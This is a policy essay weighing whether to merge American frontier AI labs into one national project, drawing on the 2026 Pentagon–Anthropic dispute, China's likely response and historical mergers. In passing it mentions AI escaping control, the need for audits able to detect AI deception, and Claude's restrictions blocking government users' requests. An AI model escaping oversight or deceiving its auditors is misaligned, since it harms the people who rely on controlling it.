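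The talks failed in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology, and days later he designated the company a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Hegseth's order threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other defence firms, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

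The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the broader measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims in August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

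The law in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The broader Washington law did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

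The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. It was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran when Lin issued her first ruling, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By June it was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to move all classified work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

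OpenAI, one of the possible replacements, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these limits largely overlap with the ones Anthropic would not give up. But OpenAI describes its role more modestly, saying that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

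### The June 2026 memorandum on AI vendors

While the lawsuits continued, Trump issued new instructions on how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes these requirements:

- Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
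- As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including companies working as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions lasting up to a year.
- They must update their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

In the memorandum, Trump criticised previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Merging all the frontier labs would create such a dependency, unless agencies were willing to use older or less capable models.

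Buying from several vendors also matches the advice in Forethought's coup report. The rule against interference is harder to reconcile with that advice, because the report recommends that labs put limits on government use into their contracts and enforce them technically. The report argues that such limits would be hard to remove because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The memorandum and the Washington ruling suggest that a government can exclude the supplier instead.

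Zvi read the memorandum as an attempt to let the government use any model it has for anything it wants. Some of the policy analysts he quotes thought it sensible. Armed forces need to know that a supplier cannot switch off a system during an operation. The memorandum also requires agencies to obey the Constitution and privacy law, but it does not settle whether training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as interference.

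### Where the dispute stands

Lin's order still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

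ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. At the start of December, Anthropic was offering its Claude Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity model to vetted public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Even the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using a Mythos model for offensive operations in June, with Anthropic engineers on site, Zvi noted.

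Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### What competition let each side do

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A lab that depended on the government for most of its money would have found refusing much harder, and a government agency could not normally have sued the president who ran it. The refusal also brought the disagreement into open court. Inside a single government-run project, the same disagreement might have been a private, perhaps classified, argument among officials.

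Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from looking elsewhere. Having several labs makes a questionable request easier to expose, because one objector is enough, but harder to block, because every lab must refuse. If each of five labs had an independent 60% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single project. The real figure would probably be higher than 8% because labs influence one another. OpenAI's limits may be an example of this influence, though the company might have adopted them anyway.

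A refusal by a privately owned single project could therefore have more effect than Anthropic's did. The Pentagon was due to take about seven months from February to move classified work to other suppliers, and after a merger it would have no equal supplier to turn to. The public would benefit only if the project's leaders refused the right requests. Officials would also have more reason to force a company to comply if they could not replace it, and Hegseth considered doing so even when he had alternatives.

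### The case for public control

Supporters of a merger can reply that power is already concentrated in five labs. A few unelected executives decide what to train and whom to serve. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger adds less to the problem if power would become concentrated without one.

Separate labs can also act together. They have cooperated on safety and called for a joint slowdown, and companies that can agree on how fast to develop AI could also agree on prices or on which customers to refuse. If they did, having five companies would give the public no more choice than having one.

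Another argument for public control is democratic. The majority in the Washington case wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks of using AI in war. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut an agency's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On this view, Anthropic was wrong to set limits on lawful military action, even if the limits were good.

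Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that a public-private project run by the United States and its allies could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or by a single country. His argument therefore supports an allied project more than an American one. Allied governments could object if the US government misused the technology, but he acknowledged that building such institutions might take years or decades.

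The Anthropic dispute also shows a weakness in relying on elections. Lin found that an elected government had illegally punished a critic, and a court stopped it at the request of a company the government did not own. Elections would offer even less protection if a president could use the project to avoid losing one.

### What would enforce safeguards in a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise development. She used interviews with specialists to design safeguards in case it does:

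- Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions.
- Work would stop if risks passed a set threshold. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that continuing was safe before each new stage.
- An internal audit team would examine how managers handled risk. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
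- Staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve each dispute instead of only recording it.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

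Warnings and audits would help well-meaning leaders who might otherwise overlook a danger. They would do less against leaders who wanted to misuse the project. Hastings-Woodhouse includes internal power grabs among the emergencies that the project should plan for, but a plan works only if someone can carry it out against the leaders' wishes. Each safeguard needs support that a powerful project might be able to remove:

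| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Board approval | Courts that enforce the law, and members whom the president cannot easily replace |
| Emergency pause by staff | People who can still stop the work after AI has taken over much of it |
| Audits | Honest records, and AI good enough to detect deception |
| Dissent process | Someone outside the leaders' control who can act on a complaint |
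| Sharing models with outsiders | A new copy each time the project builds a better model |

Hadshar and Davidson would also consider limiting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. They think all such rules are a weaker check on power than competition. A project could abandon a rule and carry on, while a company that ignores its competitors loses business.

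Rules that rest on a president's word may not last. A 2023 order by President Biden made labs share safety test results with the government, and Trump reversed it in January 2025. The vendor memorandum likewise replaced one from the previous administration. A law passed by Congress is harder to undo, but courts may not enforce every part of it when officials cite national security. The Washington judges agreed that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before it excluded Anthropic, but excused this as a harmless error. Private promises can be just as weak, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its promise to pause.

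Davidson and his co-authors still think safeguards would lower the risk substantially. Many people who would seize power if it were easy might not spend years planning to make it possible. Leaders also have a reason to support limits while none of them knows who will end up in charge, so Congress would have the best chance of imposing limits before the project became powerful.

The safeguards that are hardest to remove would let outsiders act without the project's permission. For example, Congress could have its own copy of the models and its own experts, so that the president and the project's director were not the only people with advanced AI. Congress would need new models often, since even a few months' delay could leave it far behind once AI was speeding up research. The law would therefore have to stop the project from training its next model until it had handed over the last one, and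 someone outside the project would need a way to check that it had.

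## How China might respond to a merger

Merging the American labs would end the race among them, but Chinese labs would still be competing. Supporters argue that a merger would lengthen the American lead over China, and that the project could use the extra time to be more cautious. The argument works only if China does not speed up too.

### Getting further ahead in order to pause

Hadshar and Davidson describe in their Forethought note how speeding up AI development now could let a country go more slowly later. A pause is most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is particularly useful. The leading country can pause then only for as long as its lead lasts, and speeding up now could lengthen that lead.

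Suppose American labs are 24 months from that stage and Chinese labs are 30 months away:

| What happens | US arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools its labs | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Only the US pools | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Both pool | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 months |

If only the US merged its AI labs, it could pause development for nine months and still be three months ahead, but if China merged its labs too, any US pause longer than four months would put China ahead.

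A modest speedup in China would cancel the benefit of a merger. In this example, pooling saves the US six months, a quarter of its time. If China also saves six months, only a fifth of its time, the US lead returns to six months. If both countries save a quarter of their time, the lead falls to four and a half months.

If China does not respond, it arrives in month 30 whether or not the American labs merge. The merger lets American researchers spend more of those 30 months with a system at the dangerous stage. That helps if they learn more from such a system than from earlier models. If China responds and arrives in month 22, the world has eight fewer months to prepare.

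### The gap between American and Chinese models

A starting lead of about six months is plausible, but estimates differ. Amodei has put the usual maximum at six to 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as Washington tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

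Bloomberg Intelligence reached a more worrying conclusion for the US in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The gap had fallen to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. But a gap in scores does not convert neatly into a lead in months, and gaps tend to shrink as models approach the maximum score. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese.

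Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was third in the world on another index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Neither index covers unreleased models. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months, so public comparisons may have understated the American lead during that time.

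Some Chinese progress seems to depend on American models. The FBI and two other American agencies said in September that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from these models. A merged project that kept its best model private would make distillation harder and might lengthen the American lead even without pooled chips.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data would make little difference during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks the advanced chips to make full use of it for AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

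### China is pooling resources but keeping many labs

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined China starting to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. China's actual AI industry has instead become more crowded. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reported that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had started building language models, the equivalent of Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash joining the American race. China has more than 1,100 such models, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry needs a shakeout before it can make steady profits. Market pressure could therefore reduce the number of labs even if Beijing does nothing.

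Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism". The state is leaving many developers in place while it combines some of the resources they use:

- China has begun a decades-long programme to join its computing resources in a single national grid, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).
- A new state-owned company will bring together national data resources, The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* reported.
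- More than ten Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to a new model from the company SenseTime in time for its release on 17 November. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, presented this in the state-run Global Times as a sign of closer coordination.

Beijing has set aside two trillion yuan, or $295 billion, over five years for linked data centres, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. That is about $59 billion a year, compared with the $725 billion that big American companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison leaves out private Chinese spending, and Chinese data centres are cheaper to build.

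A national computing grid might help Beijing direct chips to one lab in an emergency, but running one very large training job across distant data centres with different makers' chips would be hard. Beijing has merged large companies before, including its two main train makers in 2015, but it already owned both, whereas several of the leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private.

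### Possible Chinese responses

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China. They expect Beijing to speed up its AI development and try harder to steal American model weights. No country has merged its frontier labs, so the evidence comes from China's reactions to smaller American steps.

Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos added to China's efforts to protect its own technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. In meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. There was no report that they planned to merge the labs. The claim that China would match an American merger is therefore still conjecture, though China could probably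 centralise faster than the US if it chose to.

**Espionage.** The American agencies' accusations suggest that Chinese developers already want what American labs have, but nobody can measure how much harder they would try to get it after a merger.

**Economic retaliation.** In mid-November the US tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could use its control of minerals such as gallium and germanium, which it had banned from export to the US before temporarily lifting the ban.

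**Pressure on Taiwan.** Hadshar and Davidson suggest that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI. A blockade could do so because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. China would lose chips too, but fewer than it would have before export controls reduced its supply. However, a blockade would risk war and badly damage Chinese trade, and there is no direct evidence that an American merger would make Beijing willing to accept either.

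### Whether a national project would provoke an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case against a national push. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would try to stop it before it succeeded. Rivals might begin with spying, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres. The writers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would rest on the mistaken assumption that China would accept permanent inferiority.

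History only partly supports this. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, neither superpower attacked the other's nuclear programme, even when it feared falling behind.

Their argument also applies to any organisation's bid for dominance, so five companies racing to superintelligence could alarm Beijing as much as a single project. A merger would be most provocative if the government put the military in charge, classified the research and announced that it meant to win.

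By contrast, Aschenbrenner expects in Situational Awareness that China will launch a formidable effort whatever the US does. He thinks a government project would protect its model weights from theft and its data centres from sabotage or attack, and would give the US a "clear lead and breathing room". The US could use part of that lead to work on safety. Later, it would lead an effort to stop hostile states and terrorists from building superintelligence.

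Both sides of the debate expect hostile acts, but they disagree about whether American restraint would prevent them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a merger could start the race that Aschenbrenner regards as inevitable.

China's modest public budget fits their view, but a shortage of chips might be holding spending down. In that case, a merger could do little to speed up Chinese development in the short term, and Beijing would have more reason to turn to theft or sabotage.

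Rendall and colleagues add that states have long gone to war because they feared a rival's growing power. A 12-month lead would give American researchers more time for caution, but it could also persuade Beijing to act before the gap widened.

### Whether a project created to beat China could slow down

Hadshar and Davidson warn that a project built to beat China might find it politically hard to stop, even with a longer lead. Its leaders would not know the exact length of that lead. Suppose their estimate of Chinese progress could be wrong by six months, so they insist on staying six months ahead. They could then pause for six months if they had a 12-month lead, but not at all if their lead was six months or less.

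Qian's argument implies that this safety margin would grow with the lead. People in Washington told Qian that the US should get further ahead before slowing down, but none could say how far would be enough. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they can slow down safely, a goal that leaves open when they should start.

The current administration has given little sign that it would use a longer lead to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

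The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The US built it largely from fear of a German bomb, but the project continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. The comparison is imperfect because the US was still at war with Japan.

A merger would give someone the authority to order a pause. Aschenbrenner writes that separate labs would have to coordinate before they could use the American lead to work on safety. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when the safety results are unclear and China has reportedly stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well, but thinks companies would do worse.

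### Negotiating with one American project

A merger might make an agreement with China easier to reach and check. The government would know what its own project could do, and it could promise to stop without first persuading five companies. The agreement could also use a simple rule that bans any large American training run outside the project.

Even after a merger, inspectors would have to watch other large American data centres for secret training runs, and China would still have many labs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Merging the labs would not solve either problem. A secret national project might also be less willing than a company to admit Chinese inspectors, and there would be no American competitor to report it for cheating.

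Governments can also make agreements that bind private firms. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a Utah plant owned by the company Hercules. The US did not have to nationalise Hercules or merge it with other missile makers.

The United States and China have held their 2026 AI talks while the American labs were separate. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on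 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. They announced no limit on training or the pace of development. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day.

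Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the US opposed "globalist" regulation and would not let anyone stifle the technology. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A merger would give Trump more direct control over what the US could offer there, but it would not make him more willing to offer limits on AI.

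## What happened when earlier American rivals were merged

The United States has combined competing organisations before, often because officials thought national defence depended on it. These cases give some evidence of how mergers affect speed, cost, safety and outside scrutiny, but none is a close match for AI. In most of them the government was the main customer, engineers knew what they were trying to build, and an accident would have done little harm to outsiders.

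### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AI project, did not merge rival companies. In 1939 and 1940, university laboratories did most of the American work on uranium, largely with money from private foundations, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010). The government gradually combined this work into one programme, and in 1942 it brought in the Army because a bomb would need secrecy and very large factories.

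By May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering four ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form a uranium bomb needs, from ordinary uranium by forcing a gas through a porous barrier, spinning it in centrifuges or using magnets. The fourth made plutonium in a reactor. The scientists could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing. They also considered spending everything on the magnetic method, until Harvard's president, James Conant, talked them out of it.

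His advice proved sound. The first large unit of the magnetic plant short-circuited, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shut it down in December 1943. The gas plant still had no working barrier. Groves decided to use the methods in sequence, so that one plant's slightly enriched uranium would feed the next. Several partly successful methods worked better together than any one of them did alone, whereas the usual reason for parallel attempts is that one of them may succeed.

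Part of the answer came from outside the project. In 1940 the government's uranium committee had rejected another method, thermal diffusion, which separates uranium between a hot pipe and a cold one. Its inventor, Philip Abelson, continued the work for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Groves that Abelson's experiments deserved a closer look. Groves ordered a plant with about 20 times as many columns as Abelson's. The new plant cost about $16 million, compared with $512 million for the gas plant and $478 million for the magnetic one, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. If Groves had controlled all American uranium research from the start, he might have ended Abelson's work before the project needed it.

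The Manhattan Project took about two and a half years from Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants to the bombing of Hiroshima, and cost $2.2 billion. Groves saved time by skipping the pilot plants that engineers normally build first, but this led to long periods of repairs. Even within one programme, the institutions working on uranium competed keenly before the November 1942 decisions, and the Department of Energy history says this added to the sense of urgency.

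Central control also did not guarantee that the leaders knew about every risk. The physicist Arthur Compton began building the first reactor under the stands of a Chicago stadium without telling Groves or the project's scientific committee. After they found out, several days of checking satisfied them that a runaway reaction was unlikely. The project later put its large reactors in remote places.

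Secrecy removed most outside checks. The official history calls this an advantage, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House supported him. He did appoint a committee to review the different methods, but three of its four members came from DuPont, which he wanted as a contractor.

AI differs from the bomb in two ways that favour having several labs. The Manhattan Project had one customer, while AI labs have a great many. Its scientists also had a clear test of success, whereas nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. The two are more alike in the risk of accidents, because both could do great harm to people who had no part in building them.

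### Why the government added a second weapons laboratory

In 1952 the government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that a second group of designers reduced the risk of groupthink and blind spots.

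Livermore's job was to pursue designs different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 it was succeeding. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. These produced warheads small enough for submarine missiles and, later, explosives less likely to go off by accident. Rivalry therefore improved both the weapons' power and their safety.

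Each laboratory could also check the other's claims. Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that it would not work. But reviews between the laboratories were less frequent and less formal than they are now, and they often followed a failed test. Designers relied mainly on nuclear tests, and the United States carried out 1,032 of them between 1945 and 1992, when it stopped testing.

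Los Alamos National Laboratory describes its ties with Livermore as closer than ever, because the two labs now have to review each other's work without nuclear tests. A second group of experts is more valuable when a test cannot settle the question, and AI labs are in a similar position with their most serious question. They can test current models many times a day, but they cannot safely test whether a system far more capable than people would escape control.

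The evidence for Livermore's benefits has limits. The National Academies committee relied partly on its members' experience and on discussions with laboratory experts, and nobody can observe how Los Alamos would have done alone. Washington Monthly reports that historians think the rivalry was probably worth the resentment it caused, partly because it produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. That reason is doubtful because Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened.

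Both laboratories worked for the same government, so the case also shows that rival teams can last for decades under one owner. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, lists several forces that shaped them, including congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Rival teams inside a merged AI lab might need similar protection.

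A single organisation can get some of the same benefit. In the 1990s Sandia, the laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had its New Mexico and California sites review each other and kept their weapons teams under separate management.

The weapons laboratories had one customer, which specified the size and explosive power it wanted, while AI labs have no such specification. Fallout from early tests reached people living downwind, so outsiders bore some of the risk, and rivalry between the laboratories did not reduce the number of tests.

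### The defence mergers of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the government encouraged its defence suppliers to merge. In 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told company executives over dinner that the Pentagon's shrinking budget could not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed.

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counted the results. Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the number of main aerospace and defence contractors as 51 in 1990 and five in 2015. The same Pentagon report found fewer suppliers of particular weapons, in figures that Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) quotes:

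| Product | Suppliers before | Suppliers by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |

The Pentagon accepted that some mergers had improved companies' efficiency, product quality or internal costs, Selinger (2022) reported for the defence publication Janes. But it warned that relying on a few sources "can pose mission risk", according to Reuters' *Pentagon seeks to boost competition in shrinking defense contractor base* (2022). Clifford Chance says the Pentagon may also have to buy upgrades to a weapon from the company that made it, whatever that company charges.

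These counts do not show how much the mergers cost the public. Some of the 51 companies would have closed or left the defence business anyway when spending fell. The number of companies also does not show how many bid for each contract. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* points to other obstacles for newcomers, including the cost of equipment and of complying with procurement rules. On this view, blocking mergers would not be enough to bring competitors back.

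The clearest warning for AI is that consolidation is hard to reverse. Almost 30 years after Perry's dinner, the White House fact sheet *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding our National Security* (2022) listed steps to rebuild competition that the government had once helped to reduce. A government that regretted merging the AI labs might have the same difficulty, especially if it had also moved their staff and compute into one organisation.

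The Pentagon is nearly the only American buyer of missiles and fighter aircraft, so it can refuse to support a merger and can inspect its suppliers' costs. No AI customer has that much influence. The mergers left several companies in each category, and the main dangers they created were high prices and interrupted supply, not an accident that could spread worldwide.

### Two rocket companies become one

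The merger that formed United Launch Alliance (ULA) created a monopoly. Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only companies offering the American government medium and heavy rocket launches when they agreed in 2005 to combine those businesses in a joint venture. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had to decide whether to block the deal.

The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) explains that the two companies were not competing on price at the time because the Pentagon was covering their fixed costs under a programme that ran until 2011. They were still competing to make their rockets more capable and reliable. The merger would end that competition, along with any chance of price competition returning after 2011. Newcomers would need many years and more than $1 billion to enter the market, and the FTC was unsure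 when SpaceX would have a suitable rocket or how reliable it would be.

The FTC nevertheless allowed the merger because the Pentagon said it would make launches more reliable. A combined workforce would launch more often than either company's had, so it would gain experience faster and make fewer mistakes. Engineers could also use each company's improvements on the other's rocket. ULA would keep both rocket families, the Atlas V and the Delta IV, so a fault in one need not ground the other.

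The regulator then imposed conditions to stop the monopoly from spreading:

- ULA had to give every satellite maker the same help it gave its parent companies.
- When Boeing or Lockheed sold the government a satellite and its launch together, they had to consider ULA's competitors on equal terms, and could choose ULA only with a compliance officer's approval.
- None of the three companies could pass on other companies' confidential information.

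The FTC (2006) approved the agreement by five votes to none. SpaceX objected in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) that the merger would end any chance of competition. Northrop Grumman (2006), which made satellites and bought launches, complained that it would still depend on Boeing and Lockheed but could no longer make them compete for its business.

ULA's later launch record was very good. By its 100th mission, in October 2015, it had not lost a payload, although a 2007 launch left its spy satellites in a lower orbit than planned. SpaceX had lost a cargo ship bound for the International Space Station a few months earlier.

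It is hard to tell how much of this reliability came from the merger, because the rockets' earlier record is too short for a useful comparison. The Atlas V and Delta IV had flown only about 15 times in total before ULA took over, with one partial failure. Even if one launch in 30 failed on average, a run of 15 would have no failures about 60% of the time.

The evidence on price is clearer. The Air Force approved SpaceX for military launches in 2015 and the next year paid it about $83 million to launch a navigation satellite, roughly 40% less than the Air Force had expected to pay. ULA did not bid for that contract. In 2017 ULA's chief executive said competition from SpaceX had led the company to cut Atlas V prices by about a third. Better technology explains part of SpaceX's low price, but ULA's cuts suggest that it had been charging more, or controlling its costs less, than it would have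 with a rival.

The FTC gave great weight to the Pentagon's opinion because the Pentagon, as the main customer, would both pay the higher prices and benefit from the reliability. If AI labs merged on these terms, the harms and benefits would fall on different groups, and no single buyer could speak for them all. A launch failure also mainly harms the satellite's owner, who has a strong reason to avoid it, whereas an AI lab would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

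More launches gave ULA's engineers more practice because rockets do much the same job each time. A merged AI lab would also gain experience, but its models would keep changing. SpaceX's entry, which greatly benefited the Air Force, would have been impossible if the government had banned other companies from developing rockets. A merger meant to end the race between AI labs would probably need a similar ban on other AI developers.

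### Aircraft patents and the 1917 pool

Two other groups of rivals shared something valuable without merging. Before the First World War, the owners of the Wright brothers' patents and the owners of Glenn Curtiss's patents fought in court over who could build aeroplanes. When the United States entered the war in 1917, the government wanted aircraft quickly, without having to negotiate over each patent.

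The government used money and threats to get an agreement, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, an account of the Wrights' disputes. Officials offered a royalty of 1.25%, a quarter of what the Wright company had proposed. They promised large orders to manufacturers that cooperated and warned that the government could take over the patents of those that did not. The two main companies accepted in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

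The historical study *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* reports that the resulting Manufacturers Aircraft Association ran a pool that soon held nearly 200 patents. Members could use one another's patents and still competed to design and sell aircraft. Critics immediately attacked the pool as an illegal trust. After the war, the Wright patent helped keep cheap foreign surplus aircraft out of the American market. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department negotiated its end.

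It is less certain that the patent pool sped up aircraft production. The DH-4, the main American-built aeroplane to see combat in the war, was a British design. *The Wright Brothers' Patent Nearly Grounded American Aviation* blames the patent litigation for holding American designers back, but acknowledges that some economists think the patents were never a real barrier.

Patents are public documents, so aircraft makers needed only permission to use them. A similar AI pool would require labs to reveal secret methods to competitors. It might also speed up the race, just as the 1917 pool was meant to speed up aircraft production by ending a legal deadlock. A pool limited to safety methods would be a better match. Aircraft makers also knew roughly what a good aeroplane had to do, had civilian as well as military customers, and made planes whose crashes mostly killed the people on board.

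### Shared chip research at Sematech

Fourteen American chip makers formed the research consortium Sematech in 1987 and 1988, while losing ground to Japan. Its planned budget was $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid half. The members worked together on manufacturing methods and, increasingly, on the equipment and materials they bought from the same suppliers. They still competed to design and sell chips. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) explains why such a deal could attract rivals.

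Suppose 14 firms each pay $10 million into a shared programme worth $140 million. If a dollar of shared research is a fifth as useful to a firm as a dollar of its own, the programme still replaces $28 million of the firm's spending. When the 14 firms split the bill equally, a firm gains by joining whenever shared research is more than one fourteenth as useful as its own.

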